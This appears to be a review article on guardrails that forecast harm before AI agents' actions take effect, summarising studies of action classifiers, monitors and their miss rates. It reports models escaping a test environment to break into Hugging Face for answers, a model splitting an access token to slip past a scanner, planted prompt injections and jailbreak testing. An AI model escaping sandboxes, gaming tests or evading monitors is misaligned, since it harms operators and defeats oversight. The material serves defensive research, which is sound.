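# Predictor-based action blocking: checking an AI system's outputs against a forecast of harm before they take effect

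## How a predictor can check an AI system's actions before they take effect

Predictor-based action blocking is a safety method for AI systems. One system, the actor, proposes an answer or an action. A second model, the predictor, estimates what would happen if the proposal went ahead and how likely it would be to cause harm. A rule, the gate, then turns that estimate into a decision to release the proposal, send it back for changes or stop it. Engineers call the whole checking layer around the actor a guardrail.

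The actor is now usually a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. An LLM that can also run commands, edit files or operate a web browser for its user is called an agent. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, already include a second model that checks risky commands before they run. Both checkers mostly classify the action itself, and researchers disagree about how much an explicit forecast of harm would add.

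### Origins

The method draws on three older lines of work. The first is writing on the risks of advanced AI, where Nick Bostrom and others discussed the "oracle", a system that only answers questions and has no means of acting on the world. A predictor is an oracle that always answers the same question, which is what would happen if a given proposal went ahead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building one that has no goals of its own. The second is control engineering, where a safety filter sits between a controller and a machine such as a robot arm, and changes any command that would take the arm outside its safe range. The third is the content classifier, a model that sorts text into permitted and forbidden. It is the most similar tool in everyday products, and chatbot developers run it on both what users type and what the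 chatbot writes back.

Content classifiers suited chatbots because most of the harm a chatbot could do was through its words. Agents can also do harm directly through their actions. In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing on a benchmark of hacking skill escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test's answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the break-in public, and OpenAI (2026) reported its models' role a few days later. The models did the harm through many thousands of commands, so a filter on their written answers would have caught very little.

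OpenAI had not extended its usual safeguards to that test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company later ran its action reviewer over a set of the recorded sessions and that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI gives no rate, so this is weak evidence about how well such a reviewer would have worked during the test.

### From proposal to decision

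In a hypothetical case, a woman asks a chatbot how much paracetamol she can take for a headache. Several messages earlier, she mentioned taking a cold remedy since the morning. The chatbot drafts a reply with the usual adult dose. Many cold remedies contain paracetamol, so a reply that would normally be correct could lead her to take too much.

In the other case, an office worker asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive, and the agent drafts a command to delete a folder named "backup_old". Nobody has opened the folder for a year, but it holds the only copy of some accounts that an auditor will request next month.

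The guardrail first holds each proposed action, so the reply does not appear on the woman's screen and the delete command does not reach the drive. Holding the action matters more for the folder because nobody can undo the deletion of its only copy, while the chatbot can still correct a bad reply a minute later if the woman is still reading.

Holding every action for review would be slow, and deployed systems don't do it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Codex runs most commands inside a sandbox, a restricted area with limited access to files and the internet. Only commands that need to leave the sandbox go to a reviewing model. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to review.

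Next, the predictor receives the proposal together with its context and a definition of harm. For the dose, the context must include the earlier message about the cold remedy. For the folder, it should include the worker's request, the agent's recent commands and any office rules on keeping records. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its predictor receives six things: the current state of the screen, the action under evaluation, the user's task, a set of safety rules, the last few steps and the agent's current plan.

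Developers disagree about how much information the checking model should receive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that it cannot persuade the checker to approve a command, and removes the results of earlier commands because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. According to OpenAI's documentation, the reviewer in Codex does receive relevant results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. If the agent in the backup folder example had listed the folder's contents before trying to delete it, the Codex reviewer could see that list, but Anthropic's checker, as first described, could not. Anthropic has since restored some context. For instance, the checker now receives the current state of the code repository before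 a command that could discard unsaved changes to code.

The harm must be defined as a harm event, which is an outcome stated precisely enough that someone could later determine whether it occurred. Two examples are "the user takes more than the maximum daily dose of paracetamol within 24 hours of reading the reply" and "the deletion destroys the only copy of a file that someone in the office needs within a year". "The reply is dangerous" is too vague to be a harm event.

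The predictor then estimates the probability p of the harm event for each proposal. The gate releases a proposal only if p ≤ τ, where τ is a threshold the operator sets. Suppose p is 4% for the reply and 30% for the deletion, and τ is 1%. The gate stops both because both estimates exceed the threshold.

Some systems don't use probabilities. Chen and colleagues' predictor lists the safety rules that an action would violate, and a fixed formula converts the list into a risk score, which the gate compares with τ. An advantage of a probability over such a score is that people can check it against events. If a thousand replies each have an estimated 4% chance of ending in an overdose, about forty should end in one. This check only works for proposals that went ahead, because nobody finds out what a blocked one would have done.

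When the gate stops a proposal, the guardrail usually returns it to the actor with a reason. Told that the user may already be taking paracetamol, the chatbot drafts a new reply that asks what is in the cold remedy and explains that both sources count towards the daily maximum. The predictor now estimates 0.3%, and the gate releases the reply. The office agent could propose moving the folder to cheaper storage instead of deleting it. It could also submit the same deletion in different words, so guardrails limit the number of attempts. Chen and colleagues set a maximum number of rounds. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

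A few proposed actions can't be made acceptable by revising them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard denies", which are actions the checker should never approve, such as sending the user's secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally.

In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer refused seven of the 720 actions under review. The agent then continued by a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

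Anthropic's evidence suggests that asking a person to approve an action can be less safe than relying on an automatic checker. The company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught the command 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for the automatic checker on the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on files they cared about, so the gap may well be smaller in real offices. The testers also got worse during the session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more prompts. An office worker who gets one permission request a week is therefore probably a much better safeguard than one who gets fifty a day.

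### Two kinds of error

If the auditor's accounts had a second copy elsewhere, stopping the deletion would have been a false positive, because the deletion was harmless. If the predictor had estimated 0.5% from the folder's name, the gate would have let the deletion through, which would have been a miss. With the same predictor, a lower threshold produces fewer misses and more false positives.

In Anthropic's tests, the checker in Claude Code wrongly stopped 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be much higher or lower.

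Hugging Face ran into false positives when its staff tried to analyse the July attack with commercial AI models. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The guardrails could not distinguish people investigating an attack from people carrying one out. Hugging Face did the analysis with a model on its own machines instead.

### Forecasting and classifying

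A classifier labels a proposed action directly, whereas a forecaster first describes what would happen next, and harm is judged from that description. The description comes from a world model, which predicts how a situation will change after a given action. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work from 2018 in which researchers trained systems on model-generated sequences of events, so the systems did not have to try everything out in the real environment. More recent studies use LLMs as world models, on the theory that a model trained on many manuals and error reports has learned what commands tend to do.

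For the backup folder, a world model might predict that deleting it will free forty gigabytes on the drive and that nobody will be able to meet the auditor's request when it arrives. This forecast describes later states without rating their risk, so Chen and colleagues point out that the guardrail also needs explicit rules to tell a bad outcome from a tolerable one. In their similar example, an agent clears out old logs without doing anything visibly wrong, and a later audit then finds no trail to follow. They call a guardrail reactive if it judges only the present situation and the proposed action, and predictive if it also judges forecasts of later states.

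Classifiers and world models overlap. Anthropic instructs its checker to evaluate the real-world impact of a command, and a classifier that has learned to treat deletions as irreversible is implicitly predicting their effects. The two differ in whether they spell out later states and in how far ahead they predict, which is called the horizon. With a horizon of one step, a world model predicts the effect of the deletion itself but not the auditor's request, which comes many steps later.

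Harm can also build up over a sequence of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from internal use in which a scanner blocked one of the company's models because a command contained an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran, so the whole token never passed through the scanner. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews the full trajectory, meaning all the actions in a task and their results so far. Both this monitor and a predictor address the weakness of checking each step alone, but the monitor uses past steps to infer where the agent is heading, while the predictor forecasts the effects of the next command.

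### How much authority the forecast has

A guardrail can forecast well but do very little with the forecast. Zhao and colleagues distinguish three degrees of authority a guardrail can have and compare them experimentally. Let x be the situation, a the proposed action and π the actor.

- With no prediction, the actor simply chooses: a = π(x). The office agent issues its delete command, and only ordinary access permissions stand in the way.
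- With advisory prediction, a world model W produces a forecast r from the situation, the action and the safety rules, and the actor chooses again with the forecast in view: a′ = π(x, a, r). The agent receives a warning about the auditor and can delete the folder anyway.
- With a binding veto, a gate G turns the forecast into a decision, b = G(r), which either admits the action or returns it for revision. Each revised action goes through the same check.

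Advice makes sense when the agent is competent but lacks information. It is much less useful when the agent itself is the problem, for instance because a malicious web page has hijacked it, since the agent still makes the final choice. A veto removes that weakness but makes the predictor's mistakes binding, so if the forecast about the auditor is wrong, the office worker doesn't get the disk space.

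### Four design choices

How well this works depends on what the predictor forecasts, what counts as harm, where the threshold is set, and what happens after the predictor flags an action.

The two running examples differ greatly in how hard they are to forecast. A delete command's effect on the drive is almost certain, but it is unclear who will need the files. In the dose example, the predictor has to forecast how a person will behave when it knows her only from a few messages. She may read the reply carefully or skim it for the number.

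The definition of harm can determine whether an action is blocked before any forecast is made. If harm means losing the only copy of something, the agent may delete duplicates freely, but if it means any deletion the user did not specifically request, the gate will block a lot of useful tidying. Anthropic leans towards the stricter definition. It treats an instruction to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program's code) as too vague to authorise deleting branches on a shared server, because the user may have meant only the local ones. The Codex reviewer may approve a risky action that the user has explicitly requested. It is harder to say whether the same should hold for a woman who explicitly asks for a very high dose.

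With the estimates above, a threshold of 1% stops both proposals, 10% releases the reply and stops the deletion, and 50% releases both. The two cases may need different thresholds, since an overdose and a missing set of accounts are not equally bad.

The response to a flag also has consequences. If the gate blocks the chatbot's reply and offers nothing in its place, the woman still has a headache and a packet of paracetamol, and she may guess the dose without being warned about the cold remedy. By contrast, refusing to delete the folder does little more than use disk space.

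## The case for judging an action as it stands

A guardrail can stop a lot of harm without forecasting anything, because many harmful proposals are recognisable as soon as the actor makes them. Anthropic gives the example of a coding agent that reads a file containing a planted instruction and then tries to send the user's stored secrets to an outside address. The guardrail can block the command without reading the file or predicting what the recipient would do with the secrets, because the user never asked the agent to send them anywhere.

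Reactive guardrails, which judge a proposed action as it stands, are easier to test than forecasts of harm. A team can collect ten thousand proposed actions, label each one as harmful or harmless, and count the classifier's errors the same day. A forecast that nobody will need a backup folder within the next year can't be confirmed until the year is over.

Forecasting also takes more computation. A classifier can output a single word, while a world model has to describe a later state for every action under review, and a judge then has to assess that description. If the description is wrong, the judge may misclassify an action it would have classified correctly without the forecast. Even Chen and colleagues, who favour forecasting, avoid simulating many steps in a row because they consider such simulations unreliable on screens that can change unexpectedly.

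### How developers build a classifier for text

Most classifiers start from a written policy. Developers gather examples of text the policy allows and text it forbids, train a model to score how likely new text is to be forbidden, and set a threshold. An early example is Llama Guard (2023), an LLM that Inan and colleagues trained for this purpose.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version, which stops a chatbot from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its policy is a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden and permitted subjects. For chemical weapons, the forbidden subjects include purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include common medicines and school chemistry. Without the permitted list, the classifier would refuse far more harmless questions.

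An LLM without safety training then writes questions and answers on each subject. The developers create more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and applying known tricks for getting around safeguards, and they add ordinary harmless conversations. Finally, they fine-tune an existing LLM, training it further on the whole collection for one particular job. When a new danger appears, they can change the list and generate new examples.

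The finished system has one classifier for the user's message and another for the chatbot's answer. A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and the output classifier produces a new score after each one:

pₖ = P(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ)

Here t₁ to tₖ are the tokens written so far, and y = 1 means that the complete answer would be harmful. The guardrail stops the answer as soon as pₖ rises above the threshold, even in the middle of a sentence. Users can therefore start reading immediately instead of waiting for the whole text to be checked. The score is a limited forecast because it concerns the rest of the answer but not what the reader will do.

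Stopping an answer promptly matters as much as scoring it accurately. During testing, a fault in Anthropic's system let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one tester's apparent success depended on this fault.

### Anthropic's tests of its text classifiers

People keep looking for ways around such filters, so Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak first. A universal jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a subject. Anthropic invited 405 people, who Sharma and colleagues estimate spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None of them got the model to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

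However, the classifiers in that test refused too many harmless requests to be suitable for everyday use. Anthropic then built a more practical version. With it, the chatbot refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without classifiers. On real traffic, this version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, and running the chatbot with it took 23.7% more computation. The 3,000 hours of human testing were on the earlier version, so they provide little direct evidence about the later one.

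Another limitation of the 2025 output classifier was that it judged the answer without the question. It would have missed the danger in the paracetamol example, which lies in the woman's earlier message, and the same problem arises with weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the conversation before it. Their first version used about 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model had to read every answer.

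They reduced the extra computation by checking in two stages. The first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the chatbot already computes while writing. It adds almost no computation, so it can run on every exchange. If its score is high enough, a separate LLM reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores into a final one. The probe can be overcautious because its flags only send exchanges to the second stage. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged about 5.5% of exchanges.

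The probe also had to be trained differently. The 2025 classifier learned to give every partial answer the same label as the finished one, so a harmless opening counted as harmful if the answer later turned bad. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the points where the probe gave the highest harm scores. The probe could then give a harmless opening a low score and raise it only when the dangerous part arrived.

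The final system refused 0.05% of requests in the trial, compared with 0.38% before. Little of this improvement seems to come from the new design, because Cunningham and colleagues' own build of the older design refused only 0.073%. The saving in computing is much clearer. The new classifiers needed 3.5% of the computing power of the old ones, excluding the computing used by the chatbot itself.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. At the rate found in the older design, the same number of attempts would have turned up about four. This is encouraging, but the numbers are too small to show how much safer the new system is.

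### Grading actions on websites

A guardrail can cut off an answer halfway, but a click on "Submit" takes effect all at once, so the classifier has to judge it beforehand. Zheng, Liao and colleagues, in *WebGuard*, built a dataset for training and testing such classifiers. It contains 4,939 actions from 193 websites, each with one of three labels:

- Safe actions change nothing that lasts, such as typing a review without posting it.
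- Low-risk actions have minor effects that the user can reverse and that touch nobody else, such as adding an item to a shopping cart.
- High-risk actions have serious or irreversible effects, or may affect other people, such as posting the review or deleting an account.

Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each site looking for actions that changed something. If they could not tell how risky an action was, they could carry it out and then correct the label. The labels therefore partly reflect real consequences, although the classifier's only inputs are the page and the proposed click. The user decides whether the agent should pause for every low-risk action or only for high-risk ones.

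Zheng and colleagues first tested general-purpose models without extra training. The leading models of early 2025 averaged less than 60% accuracy across the three labels. Recall on high-risk actions, the share of them that a model correctly labels as high-risk, matters more for safety. OpenAI's o3, which is designed to reason at length before answering, scored between 26% and 51% on this measure, depending on the test set.

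Fine-tuning on 1,982 examples raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that anyone can download, from 37% to 80%, and its recall on high-risk actions from 20% to 76%. Its recall was 90% on new websites of a familiar kind, but only 67% on social media and entertainment sites, which Zheng and colleagues had left out of the training data altogether.

These results offer some support for reactive guardrails. The models that weren't fine-tuned were told to work out the likely outcome of each click before choosing a label, which amounts to a short forecast. The fine-tuned model gave the label directly and did much better. The comparison is imperfect because only the fine-tuned model had learned from the labels, and newer general models would probably do better than those of 2025. Still, a few thousand good examples may improve a guardrail more than longer reasoning does.

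Zheng and colleagues do not consider their classifier ready for use. They argue that even 95% recall would be too low for payments or legal commitments, because one risky action in twenty would get through.

### Approval classifiers in coding agents

Coding agents already rely on classifiers of this sort. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, in which a classifier approves commands in place of the user.

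Many actions in auto mode never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, partly because programmers can review and undo such edits. The classifier that checks the rest is a general-purpose LLM, which Anthropic gives written instructions with more than twenty rules about what to block. The rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, running code from untrusted sources and interfering with other people's work. The instructions also list exceptions, such as installing software that the project already lists as a requirement. Anthropic can add a rule by editing the text, without training a new model.

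Here too, the check has two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The second stage reasons in writing about the actions the first has flagged. It cleared most of the false positives but also released some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught, so the full checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of the real cases of overstepping.

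In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as permitted. A user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier would treat this as consent to overwrite the code's history. A forecast of harm would not have corrected this mistake, because the classifier had already identified the action as destructive. This is a good argument for working on rules and context before prediction.

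Better context has already helped a classifier catch more attacks. Apollo Research, an outside safety company, supplied attacks that the classifier had missed, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the code repository. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

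The reviewer in OpenAI's Codex has similar results. Trębacz and colleagues report that it caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped.

Outside tests are less favourable. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with deliberately vague requests, in which auto mode stopped only 27 of 142 actions that went beyond the user's permission. Some of the others never reached the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70.3% among the kinds of action it checks. Vague requests make permission especially hard to judge, so the miss rate is probably lower in ordinary work.

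### What the text of a command does not show

A classifier can also fail because the harm is not in the text it receives. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old files and rebuilds a program. A separate file in the project determines what gets deleted, so the same command can remove only temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

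Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind, each with a "safe twin" that had the same request and command but harmless code behind it. With no approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% did. The researchers used an OpenAI model as the classifier, however, so Anthropic's own classifier might do better.

They then gave one approving model different kinds of evidence:

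| Evidence given to the approver | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| With predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| With observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Prediction prevented much of the remaining harm but did not reduce the false positives. Some of its benefit may have come from the predicting model reading the files that the command referred to, rather than from forecasting. Wu and colleagues observed each command's effects by running it in an isolated copy of the project, and undid it if the approver objected. This raised the cost per task only from $0.017 to $0.019 on their other benchmark, and approval took about three seconds either way. A reactive guardrail can therefore get much better evidence without forecasting, but only for actions whose effects stay inside the copy, which excludes sending an email.

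A trial run also shows only an action's immediate effects, and the critics' main objection concerns harm that comes later. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that had to set up Python, a programming language, for a project. The project's instructions did not mention a virtual environment, a separate installation for one project, so an agent might change the computer's base version of Python instead. The project would then run, and the change would look like a harmless upgrade. Later, other software that depends on the old version would stop working, and the owner might have to reinstall the whole system. Chen and colleagues expect a reactive guardrail to approve the change.

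A single rule against changing the base version of Python would stop this action without a forecast. Cases that nobody has written a rule for yet are harder. Developers can add a rule after the first accident, but by then the accident has already broken someone's computer. Zheng and colleagues found a related weakness in their classifier, which labelled a "Checkout" button as high-risk although clicking it did not necessarily place an order. They suggest that better guardrails may need world models to predict what a click will do.

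## The case for predicting an action's consequences before allowing it

Supporters of predictive guardrails point to actions that look harmless but cause damage later. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has set up a program on a computer to calculate lighting for video games. The program works only with certain versions of the graphics driver. Later, the agent has to train a machine-learning model on the same computer and proposes installing a newer driver. The installation would succeed, but the lighting program would stop working.

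The install command alone doesn't reveal this problem. To find it, a guard must connect the command to the earlier work and predict how a new driver would affect that work. It must do this before the installation, because once the damage is visible, it is too late to prevent it.

A single rule about outcomes, such as "do not break software the user relies on", covers cases that would otherwise need separate rules against changing shared drivers, Python versions and system libraries. Each of those separate rules would also block many harmless updates. But the text of a command rarely shows whether it will break something, so a guard needs a forecast to apply the outcome rule.

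### Three ways to look ahead

The most literal way to forecast is a step-by-step rollout. A world model W predicts the state after the proposed action, a second prediction fills in what the agent would do next, and the process repeats:

ŝₜ₊₁ = W(sₜ, aₜ), then ŝₜ₊₂ = W(ŝₜ₊₁, âₜ₊₁), and so on

Here, s is a state, a is an action, and hats mark predictions. Errors accumulate because each prediction builds on the one before. If each step has a 90% chance of being right and one wrong step makes all later steps wrong, a ten-step rollout is right about 35% of the time. Chen and colleagues add that an attacker can plant an instruction at any stage of a task, and a rollout from the current screen can't predict it.

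In a direct forecast, the model predicts the action's likely long-term effect without predicting the steps in between. For example, it might predict that nobody will be able to trace later changes once the logs are gone. This takes much less compute than a rollout, and the forecast can be right even if the model cannot predict which screens will appear along the way. It is also vaguer, so it is harder to check afterwards.

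The third kind of prediction uses a compact risk state. A small model keeps a fixed-length list of numbers that summarises the task so far, updates it at every step, and calculates a risk score from it. This is very fast, but neither the agent nor its user can tell from the numbers what is about to go wrong.

### Forecasts tied to written rules

SafePred is Chen and colleagues' guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It uses direct forecasts. Before the task begins, an LLM reads the operator's safety documents, extracts the rules and merges duplicates. Chen and colleagues add a general rule that every action must serve the user's task.

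The predictor is an LLM that receives the screen as an accessibility tree, the text description of buttons and fields that screen readers use. It also receives at most seven steps of the task's history. It writes a short-term forecast of what will change on the screen, such as a dialog opening, and a long-term forecast of whether the action will advance the task, create an irreversible obstacle, or lead away from what the user asked for. It then lists the rules that these outcomes would break and explains why.

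The fixed formula φ turns the set of broken rules V into the risk score r:

r = φ(V), with release if r ≤ 0.7

In the four case studies that Chen and colleagues publish, every blocked action scores 0.8, whether it broke one rule or two, and every released action scores 0. The score therefore works more like a yes-or-no verdict than a graded estimate, and a threshold of 0.3 would have led to the same decisions.

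In one of these cases, an agent was about to run a script it had written that needed administrator rights. The predictor forecast that the agent would type the word "password" when the computer asked for a password. The login would probably fail, and the guessed password could end up in a log or a saved script.

When an action scores above the threshold, SafePred returns it to the agent with the forecast, the broken rule and a suggested alternative. The agent also rewrites its plan for the whole task, so that the warning still applies several steps later. In the password case, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for the user to type the password.

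Two of the other three cases involve poor work more than danger. In one, the agent kept opening the same bookmark dialog without making progress, and in the other it was about to damage a program while trying to repair it. Because of its general rule about serving the task, SafePred checks quality as well as safety, which may explain some of the results below.

### What SafePred achieved

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the agent and Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba, as the predictor. They used two benchmarks, OS-Harm and WASP. OS-Harm has desktop tasks in which the agent may follow planted instructions or misbehave on its own, and WASP has web tasks with planted instructions. The main reactive baseline was HarmonyGuard, an earlier guardrail by some of the same researchers.

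| | No guard | HarmonyGuard | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm: agent kept to the rules | 87% | 93% | 99% |
| OS-Harm: agent completed the task | 22% | 24% | 35% |
| WASP: agent kept to the rules | 54.8% | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| WASP: agent completed the task | 63.1% | 76.2% | 97.6% |

The agent became safer and also finished more of its work, which is unusual for a guardrail. However, these totals are weak evidence about delayed harm. Chen and colleagues classify 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks as carrying long-term risk, such as storing passwords in plain text. The agent followed the rules in 41 of these tasks without a guard and in all 44 with SafePred. On the other 56 tasks, the number in which it followed the rules rose from 46 to 55. Most of the improvement on OS-Harm therefore came from tasks with immediate risks, where looking ahead should matter least.

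HarmonyGuard left the number of safe long-term tasks at 41. A general safety warning in the agent's instructions raised it to 44, but the agent then completed only one of the tasks. Chen and colleagues report a 35% completion rate on the long-term tasks with SafePred, the same as its overall rate. But their other figures imply that the agent completed 11 of 44 tasks, or 25%, one more task than without a guard.

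When the researchers removed the long-term forecast, compliance on the long-term tasks fell back to about 93%. This is consistent with the forecast improving compliance, but the difference is only about three tasks. Chen and colleagues themselves say that existing benchmarks focus on immediate violations and are poorly suited to testing for delayed harm.

In a separate test, guardrails labelled each step of recorded WASP sessions as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time, HarmonyGuard 89.5%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which classifies text against a written policy, 89.4%. The OpenAI model wrongly flagged fewer safe steps than SafePred (2.5% compared with 4.5%). Since SafePred was only slightly more accurate at labelling steps, its large lead in completed tasks on WASP probably came from the advice and the revised plans.

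### How large the predictor needs to be

SafePred's performance depends heavily on the model that writes its forecasts. On OS-Harm, Qwen3-Max and another large commercial model brought compliance to 99% and 98%. Three other models without extra training, including open ones with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters, reached only 92% to 94%. With one of these three, the agent completed 19% of its tasks, fewer than with no guard. Chen and colleagues explain that the open models often mistook reasonable exploration for high risk.

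They then fine-tuned the model with 8 billion parameters to imitate the forecasts of larger ones, using only 1,417 examples and 36 hours of GPU time. The fine-tuned model, SafePred-8B, reached 94% compliance and completed 23% of tasks. The gain in compliance is at most two tasks in a hundred, though Chen and colleagues call it significant. They also drew the training examples from OS-Harm, the benchmark they used to test the model, so the test does not show how it would do on unfamiliar tasks.

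Forecasting used many more tokens and took much longer at either size. With Qwen3-Max as the predictor, average token use rose from about 133,000 to 248,000, and average running time roughly tripled. HarmonyGuard took about as long, so much of the delay comes from using a separate LLM as a checker, whether or not it forecasts.

### Training one model to forecast and judge

A model that predicts what happens next more accurately can still be worse at recognising harm. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SeerGuard*, found this with agents that operate a phone. They compared Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model that can read images, with a version that other researchers had trained to predict the next screen. The trained version answered 71.4% of questions about the next screen correctly, compared with 70.2% for the general model. But it was worse at detecting harmful runs, with an F1 score of 0.594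 compared with 0.667. F1 combines the share of harmful runs that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

Yu and colleagues therefore trained the same general model on forecasting and safety together. Recordings of phone agents causing real damage are scarce, so the researchers combined ordinary safety questions, labelled phone screens and written descriptions of risky actions in 100 popular apps. The full training set had about 148,000 examples. The resulting model answered 76.2% of the questions about the next screen correctly (people got 83.2%), and its F1 score rose to 0.723.

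SeerGuard first checks the user's instruction and rejects openly malicious ones. Then, before each step, the model receives a screenshot and the proposed tap. It briefly describes the screen it expects next, labels the action "safe" or "unsafe" and gives a reason. It doesn't produce a numerical risk score, and a single "unsafe" label ends the task. In one test, a photo app contained a planted instruction to buy 100 Nvidia shares. SeerGuard stopped the agent when it tried to open a trading app, before it could place an order. The untrained model labelled the same action safe.

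The main benchmark was MobileSafetyBench, with 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks. Yu and colleagues summarise the errors in a risk-cost score:

RCS = α × (high-risk tasks completed) + (1 − α) × (low-risk tasks refused)

Both quantities are shares between 0 and 1, and α sets how much worse it is to complete a dangerous task than to refuse a harmless one. At α = 0.8, SeerGuard lowered the score of an agent built on Qwen3-VL from 0.347 to 0.135. Instructing the agent to reason about safety by itself lowered it only to 0.317. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, SeerGuard lowered the score from 0.301 to 0.145.

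These averages hide a large drop in the share of low-risk tasks completed. Yu and colleagues report this score, and a second one that rewards correct behaviour, at several weightings, so the share of tasks completed can be calculated. With GPT-5.1, it fell from about 37% to 13% for high-risk tasks, but also from about 92% to 65% for low-risk ones. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the low-risk share fell from about 93% to 69%. Most people would not want a phone assistant that fails at a quarter of the low-risk tasks it could do before.

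Training the guard seems to have helped mainly by reducing false alarms. For the Qwen3-VL agent, an untrained guard let through about as many dangerous tasks as the trained one, but it refused about 29% of the harmless tasks, compared with 17% for the trained guard. Each check took about 1.65 seconds, but the average task became slightly shorter because SeerGuard ended some tasks early.

### Rewarding forecasts that help the judgement

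Xiong and colleagues took joint training further with VANGUARD, a guard model with 8 billion parameters that works in two stages. It first writes a few factual sentences about what the agent will probably do next, without commenting on safety. It then reads the task, the steps so far and its forecast, and chooses the label "safe", "potential_unsafe" or "unsafe". The run stops only if the label is "unsafe".

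A forecast can be accurate and still useless to the judge. It might correctly describe which email window will open and leave out that the recipient is a stranger. To discourage such forecasts, Xiong and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training favours those that earn a high reward. For each partly finished run, the model wrote eight forecasts and then eight judgements based on each forecast. A forecast S earned:

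reward = 0.5 × Sim(S, s) + 0.5 × u

Sim measures how well the forecast agrees with s, a summary of what happened next in the recorded run. The other term, u, is the average reward of the eight judgements based on that forecast, and it depends mostly on whether their labels were correct.

Rewarding both accuracy and usefulness worked better than rewarding either alone. Across three benchmarks, an average of 7.2% of dangerous runs ended in harm with the combined reward, compared with about 14.5% with the accuracy reward alone and about 12.9% with the usefulness reward alone. The agent also completed far fewer harmless tasks with either reward alone.

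The full comparison covered four benchmarks, with Qwen3-32B as the agent and six existing guards and defences as baselines. On average, 39.7% of dangerous runs ended in harm without a guard and 7.1% with VANGUARD. Xiong and colleagues emphasise VANGUARD's lead of 15.9 percentage points over the average of the other guards, but its lead over the best rival varied widely. On AgentDojo, which tests planted instructions, 5.4% of attacks succeeded with VANGUARD and 6.2% with the best rival. On LPS-Bench, which tests whether agents plan safely over long tasks, the figures were 7.5% and 32.3%. This contrast fits the claim that looking ahead matters most for delayed harm. The agent completed 68% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks with or without VANGUARD.

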